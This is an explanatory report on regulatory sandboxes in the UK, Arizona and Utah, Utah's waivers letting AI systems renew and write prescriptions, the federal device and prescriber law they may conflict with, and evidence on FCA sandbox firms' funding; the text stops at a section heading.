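# What regulatory sandboxes reveal about testing high-stakes AI outside federal oversight

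## What a regulatory sandbox is

A regulatory sandbox is a programme that lets admitted firms offer a service to real customers for a limited time, with some rules relaxed and a regulator watching. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the United Kingdom, proposed the first one in November 2015, and financial regulators in other countries soon followed. In the United States, individual states adopted the idea. Arizona opened a sandbox for financial technology in 2018, Utah's Supreme Court opened one for legal services in 2020, and Utah's legislature created one for artificial intelligence (AI) in 2024. Firms in the AI programme now test systems that renew or write prescriptions, which state law otherwise reserves for licensed clinicians.

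The name comes from software, where engineers run untested code in an isolated setting called a sandbox. *An Interim Evaluation of Utah's Legal Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornett and Bednarz, 2025) traces the legal version back to that practice. The name is a little misleading because a regulatory sandbox involves the public, while isolated code can't hurt anyone. The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox* (2015), the report that proposed the scheme, also described a "virtual sandbox" in which firms would try products on shared data without entering the market. The FCA saw no risk to consumers in that version and left it to industry to build, choosing instead to run the version with live customers.

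Official definitions differ in emphasis. The FCA described a sandbox as a "safe space" in which a business can test without immediately facing all the normal regulatory consequences. The OECD's *Regulatory Sandbox Toolkit* defines the purpose as understanding an innovation's risks and opportunities and developing suitable rules for it. A sandbox that helps a good product reach the market succeeds by the FCA's wording, but the OECD's wording also requires the regulator to learn what the rule should be.

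One of the FCA's examples from 2015 was automated financial advice. A firm would offer its algorithm to a limited number of consumers, and human advisers would review each piece of advice before any transaction went through. The firm would learn how people used the service and how the algorithm compared with human judgment.

### What a sandbox is not

A no-action letter is a regulator's statement that it does not intend to take enforcement action over a described product. The FCA offers these letters inside its sandbox, but it planned to issue one only where it was reasonably satisfied that the test broke none of its requirements. The letter does not change the firm's liability to its customers. If a test would clearly break a rule, the firm needs a waiver, which is the regulator's promise not to apply a specific rule to that firm. The FCA may grant a waiver only if compliance would be unduly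 burdensome or would not serve the rule's purpose, and only if the waiver would not harm the FCA's own objectives. The sandbox is the programme in which the FCA uses these letters and waivers, and it has an entry test, limits, monitoring and an end date.

Arizona's regulatory sandbox lets a firm trade temporarily without an ordinary licence, which is a standing permission for anyone who meets the standard conditions. *First in the Nation* (Watkins, Daniels and Slayton, 2018) compares the applications for the two; Watkins and Daniels had helped to write the Arizona legislation. The sandbox application requires similar information in much less detail. For instance, a firm can send unaudited financial statements and need not file separately for each branch and manager. In exchange, it accepts a cap on customers and a deadline. Britain's sandbox is less distinct from ordinary licensing. A firm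 that wants to test a regulated activity must still obtain authorisation first, but this is restricted to the agreed test. In its 2022 guide for applicants, the FCA insisted that the sandbox "is not a regulatory exempt space".

A sandbox resembles a clinical trial, especially when it tests medical AI, but the two can differ on consent. One option in the FCA's 2015 report was to test only on customers who had given informed consent, as medical researchers normally do. The FCA preferred to settle protections case by case. It thought that consent would work only for sophisticated customers, that people who knew they were in a test would behave differently, and that cautious people would drop out and skew the results. It even left open testing on customers who did not know about the test, if the other safeguards were strong enough.

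Trials and sandboxes also differ in what they can measure. Researchers design a trial to estimate an effect, usually against a comparison group. The FCA agrees outcome measures with each firm, but neither its entry criteria nor Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024), the statute behind the state's AI sandbox, calls for a comparison group. The statute originally required Utah's AI office to work with participants on benchmarks and to assess outcomes. The Utah Legislature removed that requirement in its *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026), although the office must still report outcomes to a legislative committee every year.

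A regulatory sandbox waives a rule temporarily and only for participating firms, whereas outright deregulation removes it for everyone indefinitely. Participants must still obey all other laws. Consumer lenders in Arizona's sandbox, for example, remained subject to the state's interest caps of 36% on the first $3,000 of a loan and 24% on the rest.

### The FCA's four steps

The 2015 report set out a "firm journey" in seven boxes, which reduce to application, selection, testing and exit. The FCA has adjusted the details since it first took applications in June 2016 but kept the sequence.

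To apply, the firm submits a testing proposal and explains how it meets five criteria. The product must be meant for UK financial services, be new or significantly different from what exists, and offer consumers an identifiable benefit. The firm must also have a real need for the sandbox and have done its background research. The later guide calls this last criterion "readiness", and firms are expected to have a working version of the product.

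**Selection.** The FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox* describes the current procedure. Staff take two to three weeks to decide whether a proposal deserves full assessment. A panel of senior decision makers then considers it, usually within 8 to 12 weeks. An accepted firm works with a case officer to settle a test plan, which specifies the regulatory tool the firm needs, how many customers it may serve, what it must report and how it will protect people.

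During testing, the firm serves real customers on a small scale for about six months while the sandbox team monitors the test. According to the FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017), every firm must have an exit plan so that the test can stop at any point with minimal harm to customers.

**Exit.** The firm submits a final report within three months of finishing the test and decides whether to offer the product more widely. If it held a restricted authorisation, it applies to have the restrictions lifted and is then regulated like any other firm.

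This last step requires an ordinary status to move into. A lender can apply for a lender's licence, but it is much less clear what the equivalent would be for software that does a clinician's work.

### Why the states can do this

The FCA is a national regulator. In the United States, permission to work in a regulated occupation mostly comes from a state. State boards license doctors, state courts control admission to the practice of law, and state finance departments license many lenders and money transmitters. States have this authority under the general power over health, safety and welfare that the federal Constitution left to them. This leads to a lot of duplication. Watkins and colleagues counted more than 115 licensing and compliance regimes that a financial firm faces if it wants to launch nationally.

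A state that requires a licence can also make exceptions to that requirement, and this power is the legal basis for every state sandbox. The state can relax only its own rules, so federal law still applies.

Authority is also divided within a state. In Standing Order No. 15, which appears in committee papers of the Utah Supreme Court (2025), the justices relied on the Utah Constitution for exclusive authority over the practice of law, but they also described its limits. They noted that when someone holds both law and medical degrees, the court governs only that person's legal work. The legislature and the executive regulate real estate agents, except for the legal forms agents complete for customers. This division is why the court oversees Utah's legal sandbox, while the Department of Commerce oversees its AI sandbox.

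### The Arizona and Utah programmes

Arizona's governor signed the country's first fintech sandbox into law in March 2018, and it took effect that August. The attorney general runs the sandbox. According to the Arizona House of Representatives' bill summary, *HB 2434*, the attorney general must consult other state agencies but alone decides whom to admit, normally within 90 days, and rejected applicants cannot appeal. The programme mainly covers money transmission, consumer lending and investment advice. Participants have 24 months to test and can ask for one more year if they need it to obtain a licence. Legislators set the programme to expire on 1 July 2028.

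Utah's legal services sandbox began on 14 August 2020 with the Utah Supreme Court's Standing Order No. 15. The court wanted to narrow a large gap in access to legal help. It cited an April 2020 analysis that put unmet legal need at 82% among Utahns living at or below twice the federal poverty level, and it concluded that volunteering by lawyers would never close the gap. The sandbox lets firms try business models that would otherwise break the rules against nonlawyer ownership or the unauthorized practice of law (UPL), which means providing legal services without a law licence. An Office of Legal Services Innovation reviews applicants and recommends which to admit, and the justices decide.

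The Utah Supreme Court first gave its regulatory sandbox two years. In the spring of 2021, the justices voted unanimously to extend it to seven years, moving the end date to August 2027 (Utah Courts, *Utah Supreme Court to Extend Regulatory Sandbox to Seven Years*, 2021). The programme has since entered what the Utah State Bar's *Utah Office of Legal Services Innovation* page calls "Phase 2", and the bar now houses its operations.

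The third programme, Utah's, has the widest reach. In 2024 the state legislature set up an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and, within it, an Artificial Intelligence Learning Laboratory, under Title 13, Chapter 72 of the Utah Code. Anyone who uses or wants to use AI in the state may apply for a "regulatory mitigation agreement", Utah's form of waiver. The applicant has to show that it is technically competent, has enough money to meet its obligations during the test, has a plan to monitor and minimise risks, and will suitably limit the scale of the test. It must also show "potential substantial consumer benefits that may outweigh identified risks". This is a fairly soft standard, because the benefits need only be potential and the applicant need only show that they may outweigh the risks.

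An agreement can cover any "law or rule that might impede or interfere with" the use of the technology, provided that the head of the agency concerned also signs. The chapter does not list which laws can be waived. Since May 2026 the judiciary can also be a party. The agreement may give the firm time to correct a violation before penalties follow, reduce civil fines, or set other terms to fit the product. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Mitigation Agreement with ElizaChat* describes an early example. In December 2024 the office gave ElizaChat, which makes a mental wellness app for teenagers, 30 days to fix the problem if the app strayed into conversations that require a therapist's licence. The agreement also required the company to have a protocol for passing severe cases to trusted adults.

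A first agreement may last up to 12 months. The 2024 text allowed one 12-month extension, and the 2026 amendments allow two, so a participant can now operate under a waiver for up to three years. The office must audit participants regularly and may end an agreement at any time and for any reason.

Utah Code's *Repeal dates* (2025) schedules the chapter's repeal for 1 July 2027. In the Utah Legislature's *2026 Interim Sunset Reviews* (2026), legislative staff list it among the provisions due to lapse without a formal review. Unless legislators act in their 2027 session, any full-length agreement signed after 1 July 2026 would outlast the statute that authorised it.

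### Promises and fears

Supporters make three promises for sandboxes: consumers stay protected, regulators learn, and useful services arrive sooner.

They do not all mean the same thing by "protected." Watkins and colleagues argued that Arizona could lower barriers to entry without weakening protection, because fraud law still applied and the attorney general gained new monitoring powers. Utah's justices promised less. In their standing order, they accept that some harm will occur, call for thresholds of acceptable risk, and measure that risk against the help people can actually get. In many cases people can get no help, so a service could pass the Utah test and still be worse than a competent lawyer.

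The promise of learning is most explicit in Utah's AI statute, which lists researching risks and recommending legislation among its laboratory's purposes. To support the promise of speed, the FCA estimated that regulatory uncertainty can lengthen the time to market by about a third, at a cost of roughly 8% of a product's lifetime revenue, and can lower a firm's valuation by about 15%. These figures came from studies of medical technology and biopharmaceuticals, so they were weak evidence about British finance in 2015. They may be more relevant to the medical products that states now admit to sandboxes.

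A main fear about sandboxes is regulatory capture, in which an industry steers regulation towards its own interests and away from the public's. Sandboxes create an opportunity for this because officials spend months helping a firm design its test and may come to want the test to succeed. The FCA also had a promotional motive from the start. In its 2015 report, it listed keeping the UK as Europe's leading fintech hub among its reasons to act.

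The other fear is a race to the bottom, in which states weaken protections to attract firms and end up with weaker rules than they would choose together. Arizona's drafters openly described attracting firms as a benefit, writing that a state that cut the cost of innovation while protecting consumers would probably draw innovators from other states and overseas. In Utah, the committee reviewing the legal sandbox complained in a February 2026 interim report to the Utah Supreme Court that some early participants from outside the state had exploited the relaxed rules to market themselves, often without showing any clear benefit to Utahns.

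## What federal law still covers when a state grants a waiver

In January 2026, Utah used its AI sandbox to let a system from the health technology company Doctronic renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs. In October, it let a system from Nolla Health write first-time prescriptions for acne, according to Bruce (2026) in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*.

The Doctronic pilot is outside federal oversight in that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, does not supervise it, but federal rules still apply. The Next Web (2026) identified the rule that Utah waived for Doctronic as the state's law on unprofessional conduct. *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*, by the law firm Sheppard Mullin, described the relief more broadly, as covering state statutes on licensing, scope of practice and telehealth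 prescribing. On either description, the agreement protects the company only from Utah's regulators.

Some federal law applies without controversy. HIPAA, the 1996 health privacy law, still limits what a prescribing company may do with patients' records. The disputed questions are whether the software is a medical device and whether it can legally be a prescriber.

### When software is a medical device

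The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a device largely by its purpose, so a product intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease can be a device even if it is only software. A company needs the FDA's permission before selling a device, unless the device belongs to an exempt low-risk type. The FDA can clear a device that is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, classify a new type of device that poses low or moderate risk, or approve a high-risk device after a fuller review of the evidence.

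In 2016 Congress removed some software from the definition through the 21st Century Cures Act. The exclusion is for clinical decision support, which is software that helps a clinician to decide. The FDA explains how it interprets the exclusion in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that it last revised on 29 January. To qualify, the software must meet all of these conditions:

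- It does not acquire or analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests and monitoring equipment.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's history or a clinical guideline.
- It supports a health care professional or makes recommendations to one.
- It lets that professional check the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

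Doctronic's chatbot asks patients about their prescriptions and medical history and checks a national pharmacy database. Those inputs probably satisfy the conditions on data. The conditions about the professional are much harder to meet. The FDA defines a health care professional as an individual licensed, registered or certified by a state or other governing body, so the software cannot act as its own professional. Under the guidance, software is a device if it makes recommendations to patients or caregivers, or if it produces a specific treatment "output or directive". When the AI sends a renewal to a pharmacy without a doctor, it has made the treatment decision, and there is no professional to receive a recommendation.

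The FDA's closest example is perhaps a program that calculates insulin doses for a diabetic patient from meals, glucose readings and expected exercise. The FDA calls this program a device, partly because it is not meant for a professional. The comparison is imperfect because an insulin dose is also urgent, while a blood pressure refill usually isn't. A service that assessed acne from photographs would have an additional problem, because the FDA treats any picture that software analyses for a medical purpose as a medical image, even if someone took it for another reason.

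Utah's pilots start with a doctor reviewing every prescription. At that stage the software looks more like decision support, because the doctor sees each proposed renewal and can refuse it. Under the 2026 guidance, software may recommend a single option to a professional, such as a particular antibiotic, if only that option is clinically appropriate. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software as long as it meets the other conditions. But Utah plans to remove the doctor from most cases, so a firm that advances through the state's stages loses its best argument for the federal exclusion for decision support.

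The guidance does not bind the FDA or anyone else, and it does not directly address medical chatbots, as the law firm Frier Levitt pointed out. Device status also would not determine how strictly the FDA treated the product, because the agency has other policies under which it leaves some low-risk software alone. Doctronic's system might be difficult to fit under those policies, since its list of drugs includes blood thinners.

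### Who may write a prescription

Under a separate rule in the Act, a pharmacy may dispense a prescription drug only on the order of "a practitioner licensed by law to administer such drug". Dispensing without a valid order misbrands the drug, which is a federal offence. Pharmacists may give refills that the original prescriber authorised, but a renewal extends the treatment after that authorisation has run out, so someone must count as the new prescriber.

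As long as a doctor approves each renewal, the doctor can serve as the practitioner "licensed by law". Once the AI acts alone, whether it can fill that role depends on what the phrase means. Because federal law leaves states to license practitioners, Utah can reasonably argue that if it permits software to prescribe, the software is licensed for federal purposes too. The weakness in this argument is that Utah has issued a waiver, which lifts the state's penalties for acting without a licence but does not grant one.

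Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks the difference is mostly in the label. He told the Associated Press that the pilot amounted to giving a medical licence to something that is not human, "whether or not we want to call it that" (*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). A court might disagree. Lawmakers in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services formally, and such a statute would give an AI prescriber a firmer basis than a waiver does.

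Even if Utah's permission is enough within Utah, it may not be enough in other states. The law firm Quarles notes in *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals* that most state pharmacy and medical laws assume a human prescriber. A pharmacist in another state who receives an AI renewal has to decide whether it is valid there, and may not be able to tell that an AI issued it. Some states are restricting AI instead. Since January 2026, Oregon has prohibited any "nonhuman entity" from using a nursing title.

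Federal requirements are stricter for controlled substances, drugs with a potential for abuse such as opioids and many stimulants. To prescribe them, a prescriber generally needs a registration from the Drug Enforcement Administration as well as state authority, and a state waiver cannot provide that registration. Utah excluded controlled substances from the Doctronic pilot, along with pain medicines, stimulants for attention disorders and injectable drugs. This exclusion keeps the pilot out of the area where the federal rules on prescribers are clearest and the criminal penalties most serious.

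### Device or doctor?

The legal scholars Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen and the physician Ravi Parikh argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that federal device law probably covers the Utah system. The University of Illinois College of Law's summary of their article, *Is Utah’s first-in-the-nation pilot program allowing AI to renew prescriptions legal*, describes serious questions about the system's efficacy and legality. Bressman (2026) also concluded, in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, that the use meets the definition of a device according to the FDA's own guidance.

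Utah and Doctronic argue that prescribing is part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. State senator Kirk Cullimore, who sponsored the sandbox law, cited the principle of "doctor, not device" in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*. Lowell Schiller, a former chief counsel of the FDA, similarly said that a system designed to renew prescriptions is effectively practising medicine and would typically fall under state regulation, according to *Utah Launches First U.S. Program Allowing AI to Renew Medical Prescriptions*.

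This reading draws on a long tradition of federal restraint. The FDA decides which drugs and devices companies may sell, but it generally does not tell doctors how to treat individual patients. Doctors may prescribe an approved drug for a use that the FDA never reviewed. For devices, the Act similarly preserves a practitioner's authority to prescribe or administer "any legally marketed device" within a legitimate relationship with a patient. This provision protects a practitioner who uses a device that is already lawfully on the market. If Doctronic's AI is a device that needed authorisation and never received it, the provision does not make it lawful to sell.

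The underlying disagreement is about whether software stops being a device when it does a doctor's job. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and gives a result without a clinician interpreting the image. The FDA regulated it as a device, even though diagnosis is as much a part of medicine as renewing a prescription. *Evaluating commercial multimodal AI for diabetic eye screening* describes autonomous eye examination as a "pioneering precedent" for medical AI in both regulation and randomised trials. The IDx-DR case isn't an exact match, because software that analyses images can never use the decision-support exclusion, but it counts against the idea that autonomy takes software outside the FDA's reach.

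Both sides may be partly right. A surgeon needs a state licence, and federal device law still covers the surgeon's instruments. Utah could similarly decide that an AI may practise medicine in the state while the FDA decides whether the company may sell it. The device reading seems to fit the statute's wording better, at least once no doctor reviews the prescription in advance.

The practice-of-medicine reading is stronger as an argument about what the law should be than about what it is. Bressman thinks the FDA's device framework suits narrow tools, such as a program for reading CT scans, whose performance researchers can measure on a fixed set of tasks. A generative model can interpret a laboratory result, suggest a dose and counsel a patient, which makes it more like a human practitioner. He would therefore prefer to license AI, but with national standards and tests of competence before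 deployment, including tests for invented facts and for excessive agreement with the patient. On this view, Doctronic is right to classify its AI as practicing medicine, but Utah has not required the tests that should come first.

### What the FDA has done about Utah

The FDA has done very little in public. Bressman reported in April 2026 that the agency had not commented on the pilot and that Doctronic said it had not communicated with the FDA. In July, an FDA spokesperson told the Associated Press that the agency had not authorised any AI chatbots but was committed to encouraging medical innovation while keeping safety central. Doctronic's executives declined to say whether they had sought permission. Adam Oskowitz, a cofounder, said the company tries not to get "too deep into the weeds on the regulatory side".

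The FDA's inaction matters more than it would under many other laws because only the government can enforce the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, so patients and competitors cannot sue to enforce it themselves. *Utah Pilot Program for Medication Renewals with AI Perverts Medical Practice*, in which the consumer group Public Citizen opposed the pilot, quotes a warning from Gerke and her co-authors that "nothing will happen" if the FDA does not act against Doctronic.

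Schiller suggested that the FDA could choose not to act even if it had authority, and compared the situation to medical marijuana. Federal authorities have largely tolerated state-approved marijuana businesses even though federal law prohibits what they sell. Similar tolerance could allow the pilot to continue, but it would not make the pilot lawful. Doctronic has less protection than a no-action letter would give it, because the FDA has not publicly said it will leave the company alone. The agency could change course under this administration or the next.

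The FDA is willing to relax its own requirements in exchange for data. *Testing the Future of AI*, by the law and consulting firm Manatt, describes a pilot the agency announced in December 2025 called Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes, or TEMPO. The FDA selects makers of digital devices for chronic conditions and does not enforce some requirements, including premarket authorisation, while the firms collect and report patient data. TEMPO is effectively a federal sandbox. The absence of a comparable arrangement for Utah's AI prescribers therefore looks like a choice, since the agency already has a way to supervise a product it has not yet authorised.

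### The federal route for a test

If an AI prescriber is an unauthorised device, the usual way to test it on patients is a clinical study under an investigational device exemption. The exemption lets researchers use the device while they gather evidence of its safety and effectiveness.

The company first writes a study plan and assesses the risk. For a study of significant risk, it must apply to the FDA, which has 30 days to block the study. An ethics committee, called an institutional review board, must also approve the plan. For a study of lower risk, the committee's approval is enough. A study of an autonomous prescriber could well count as significant risk, since mistakenly renewing a blood thinner can cause internal bleeding.

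Patients must normally give informed consent. Researchers must tell them that they are taking part in research, what the foreseeable risks and alternatives are, and that they may refuse. The consent form may not waive their legal rights or release the company from liability for negligence. During the study, researchers must promptly report serious unexpected harm from the device to the company and the ethics committee, and the company must evaluate the harm and report its findings to the FDA. The company may charge participants only enough to recover its costs.

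Utah's pilot reproduces some of these protections. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* summarises an assessment by Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy. She credited the pilot with having physicians review early cases, escalating complex cases to clinicians, contractually banning the use of patient data for other purposes, and requiring that patients be told they are dealing with an AI. Doctronic must also send the state monthly reports on approvals, denials and safety trends. The review of every early case is stricter than anything the federal exemption automatically requires.

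The largest differences are in independence and consent. A federal ethics committee needs at least five members, including one from outside the sciences and one with no other tie to the institution. Utah's oversight board also has five members, but all are AI specialists and none is a doctor. The sandbox statute does not require an ethics committee's approval for admission. Telling patients that they are talking to an AI is also much less than explaining an experiment's risks and alternatives and asking for their consent.

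Mello was also concerned about liability, because Doctronic's terms of service disclaim responsibility for harm its products cause. Federal rules prohibit this sort of language in research consent forms. The state arranged for malpractice coverage of the AI's decisions, so injured patients may have some recourse, though Sheppard Mullin considers the liability rules unsettled.

The evidence requirements differ too. A federal study starts with a plan for measuring whether the device works. In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (Stanford Law School, March 2026), Mello found limited evidence of the system's performance before deployment and no plan for an independent evaluation afterwards. By July, Utah had released some initial data and Doctronic was promising peer-reviewed studies. The company's only publication at that point was about how well the AI diagnosed patients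 and did not cover renewals.

Researchers could study an AI prescriber in a trial. *Factors Affecting the Receptiveness of Chinese Internists and Surgeons* followed a registered prospective trial in which the same researchers tested an autonomous AI agent. The agent prescribed a drug to prevent severe graft-versus-host disease, in which donated cells attack the patient's body after a transplant. That trial was a proof of concept with one drug and a closely monitored group of patients. A trial covering 190 drugs would be far larger, though a smaller list would have made a conventional study easier. Some of the delay and cost would fall on people who currently struggle to get renewals, especially in rural areas with few doctors. Mello took the benefit of easier renewals seriously and thought the pilot deserved analysis rather than outright dismissal.

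### Proposals to move the line

Several federal proposals would change the division between state and federal authority. The most direct is the Healthy Technology Act, which Representative David Schweikert introduced in January 2025. Its central clause would let AI count as a "practitioner licensed by law" if a state statute authorised the AI to prescribe the drug and the FDA approved, cleared or otherwise authorised the technology (AGORA, *Healthy Technology Act of 2025*, 2025).

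The bill would therefore settle in principle whether AI can prescribe, but firms would still face federal review, and Doctronic's system would still need FDA authorisation. Utah might also need a more specific law, because its sandbox statute never mentions prescribing. Bressman argues that the bill's existence suggests the law is at least unsettled until Congress passes it. This is fairly weak evidence, since legislators often introduce bills to clarify powers that may already exist. PolicySoup's *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (2025) still listed the bill as being in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce in July 2026.

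The *SANDBOX Act*, which Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, would go further by creating a federal sandbox. An AI company could ask the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy for a waiver of federal agency rules. The office would send the request to the agency responsible, which would have 90 days to decide and could ask for 30 more. If the agency missed the deadline, the office would presume that the agency did not object. If the agency refused, the company could appeal to the office's director, who could overrule the agency.

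A waiver would last two years and could be renewed up to four times, for a maximum of ten years, compared with three years in Utah. The director would have to renew it unless circumstances had materially changed or the company was violating its agreement. In return, companies would have to report harmful incidents within 72 hours and tell the public that the product was being tested. Consumers would keep their existing rights to sue for damages. The office would also accept joint applications for state and federal relief, which could close the gap in which Utah's pilots now operate.

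The SANDBOX Act may not allow waivers of all the FDA's approval requirements, although Manatt expects that companies could use it to seek them. The bill's definition of what can be waived covers agency rules and guidance, including rules that a statute requires an agency to adopt, but does not mention the statute itself. Congress wrote the licensed-practitioner requirement and the basic duty to obtain device authorisation into the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, so a company might get relief from the FDA's regulations and still have to comply with those provisions.

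The bill made no progress in 2025, and PolicySoup's *SANDBOX Act* (2025) still showed it in the Senate Commerce Committee in June 2026. Opponents still took it seriously. On 22 September 2026 the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, published *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse*, which attacked the bill as a mechanism for broad federal deregulation. Senator Mike Lee has proposed another federal sandbox, which the White House's regulatory review office would run and which would be open to products and services generally. Congress.wiki's *PIONEER Act* (2026) recorded no progress on that bill after its introduction in March. Any of these bills that Congress does not pass will lapse when its term ends on 3 January 2027.

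Other proposals concern preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a uniform national policy. Quarles says Utah's pilot appears to conflict with the order because it adds to the differences between states. Sheppard Mullin also sees a possible conflict but notes that the pilot fits the administration's support for innovation. Sheppard Mullin's view is more persuasive as long as the order mainly targets state burdens on AI, because Utah's waiver removes one of those burdens. Either way, the order did not repeal state authority over medical practice, and a president cannot do that by executive order alone.

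Thomason, Bucshon and colleagues (2026) recount in *The history of state preemption and medical device regulation* that inconsistent state rules governed medical devices until Congress created a national system in 1976. They warn that state AI laws could bring back the same fragmentation. The 1976 law preempts certain state requirements that differ from federal ones or add to them, so it mainly constrains states that are stricter than the FDA. A waiver like Utah's adds no requirement, so the law has little to preempt, and federal device rules continue to apply alongside the waiver.

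Newer drafts target AI laws specifically. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June on a proposal from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. For three years, it would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models," according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Utah's agreements would probably survive because they govern how a company uses AI to treat patients. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that senators were negotiating a draft in September that would impose a duty of care on AI firms, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

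The Senate proposal's effect on Utah would depend on how it defined a state AI law. A broad definition could cover the statute that authorises the sandbox but not the state's ordinary medical licensing laws, because they do not mention AI. Preemption would then cancel the waivers, and companies such as Doctronic would again have to comply with those licensing laws.

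## Who is admitted, and what admission does for a firm

The FCA accepted about a third of the applications to its first five rounds, and a tenth of those in the year to March 2026. Firms want a place partly for the credibility it brings. This certification effect matters most to young companies with no track record to show investors. Economists have measured how British firms fared after they entered, and their work is probably the best causal evidence on regulatory sandboxes, but it doesn't cover how the firms' customers fared.

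### Getting in

The FCA took firms in groups, called cohorts, until 2021 and has since assessed applications as they arrive. Its reply to a freedom of information request, the FCA's *Information on number of sandbox applications received from 2021-2025* (2026), gives these figures:

| Period | Applications | Accepted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohorts 1 to 5 (2016 to 2019) | 375 | 131 | 35% |
| Cohort 6 (2020) | 68 | 22 | 32% |
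| Cohort 7 (2021) | 58 | 13 | 22% |
| April 2023 to March 2024 | 43 | 4 | 9% |
| April 2024 to March 2025 | 52 | 16 | 31% |
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 142 | 14 | 10% |

Applications almost tripled in the last year, but the FCA admitted two fewer firms than the year before. Staff time may now limit admissions as much as the quality of the applicants does. Some recent applications may still have been awaiting a decision, so the latest admission rate could rise a little.

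Some firms are admitted but never run a test. The FCA accepted 50 of 146 applications in its sandbox's first year, and 41 went on to test, according to Financial Reporter's *90% of FCA's Sandbox firms heading towards launch*.

Applicants most often fail the FCA's entry criteria on need and novelty. The FCA's *Theme 4*, a page of performance figures, reports that 59% of the applications it declined in 2025/26 did not show a need for support and 58% did not show genuine innovation. An application can fail on several grounds. *Innovation Insights*, also from the FCA, lists business models that the regulator often refuses, including "buy now, pay later" credit and personal finance apps that resemble mature products. The FCA gives priority to qualifying firms that can start a live test and apply for authorisation within three months.

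Failure on consumer benefit, a criterion that also covers how a firm will protect customers from the product's risks, contributed to 48% of refusals in 2023/24 and 18% in 2024/25. These figures, from the FCA's *DI-M02*, cover all the regulator's innovation services, not only the sandbox. An investor who hears that a firm was admitted can infer that the FCA thought the product was new and could benefit consumers. The FCA has not yet established that the product is safe in use, which is partly what the test is for.

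In 2025, 87% of the firms applying to the sandbox or to the FCA's advice service were start-ups with fewer than ten employees. About 70% of sandbox applications come from firms no more than two years old, according to the FCA's *What we're learning from firms engaging with our innovation services* (2026). In a survey by the consultancy Deloitte and the trade body Innovate Finance, reported by FF News, some participants called acceptance a "badge of honour" and said it had raised their standing with customers and investors.

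One of the FCA's own examples is Amplifi, which uses AI to make financial disclosures clearer. It raised about £2.7 million after taking part in the sandbox and other FCA work. But a firm good enough to get in might have raised that money anyway, so the example can't show that the sandbox helped.

### What happened to British firms after they entered

Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2024), in *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, tried to solve this problem by comparing admitted firms with each other. The first five cohorts entered at different times between November 2016 and April 2019, so the researchers could check whether a firm raised more money after entry, relative to firms that had yet to enter. Because every firm in the comparison was eventually admitted, the FCA's preference for promising firms should affect the result less.

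The method works only if a firm's date of entry is unrelated to how well it was about to do. The team's working paper, *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (2020, revised 2023), describes two checks. Firms in different cohorts were mostly alike in age, revenue status and other respects, although the fifth cohort had fewer London firms and the third had more male chief executives. Earlier entrants also had not been raising more money than later entrants in the year before they entered. These checks are reassuring, but the researchers acknowledge that a firm might still enter just as its product is improving, or might put off raising money until it has a place.

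They also compared participants with fintech firms that never entered the sandbox, matched by age, industry, location, business status and the chief executive's gender.

The researchers counted 375 applicants and 118 admitted firms. The FCA counts 131 acceptances for those cohorts, and the difference probably arises because its public list includes a firm only once testing begins. The researchers found 106 of the 118 in PitchBook, a database of private investment. They removed firms with incomplete records and those belonging to large companies such as HSBC, which left 56. For the second comparison, they matched 54 of these to 158 firms outside the sandbox.

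After entry, firms raised 15% more capital than firms that had not yet entered, a difference the researchers put at about $700,000 over two years. The probability of raising any capital in a given quarter rose by 3.1 percentage points, about half the 6.1% average. Comparing sandbox firms with firms outside the sandbox produced nearly the same results. By early 2022, about 75% of the sandbox firms were still operating, against 60% of the matched firms. Sandbox firms were also more likely to receive a patent after entry, but patent offices are slow, so some of these grants must reflect work done before entry.

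### How solid the 15% is

Readers can't safely treat the 15% as a percentage change, because it depends on the unit the researchers used for funding. Firms raised nothing in about 94% of the quarters studied, and zero has no logarithm, so the researchers added one to every amount before taking logs. Economists can usually read a small effect on a logged amount as a percentage, but with so many zeros, the result depends on whether the amounts are in dollars or millions of dollars. The largest quarterly amount in the data is $387 million and its logged value is 1.583, which implies that the unit was $100 million.

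The $700,000 figure has the same weakness. It is 15% of $4.7 million, which the paper calls the average deal. But $4.7 million is the average over all quarters, including those without a deal. The increase in the probability of raising money does not depend on units and is the better figure to remember.

Even that result rests on only about 55 firm-quarters in which a firm raised money, or 6.1% of the 908 in the sample. The researchers discarded 83 deals with no recorded size and 36 with no date, and treated quarters without a usable deal as zero. If journalists and databases recorded deals more fully once a firm was in the sandbox, some of the apparent increase would come from better records.

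The survival gap has another possible explanation. A firm had to be operating to enter the sandbox, but a matched outsider could have failed before its counterpart entered, which would make the sandbox firms look more resilient than they were. The FCA's preliminary figure, that around 71% of past participants were still active in September 2026, has no comparison group.

### Why investors might respond

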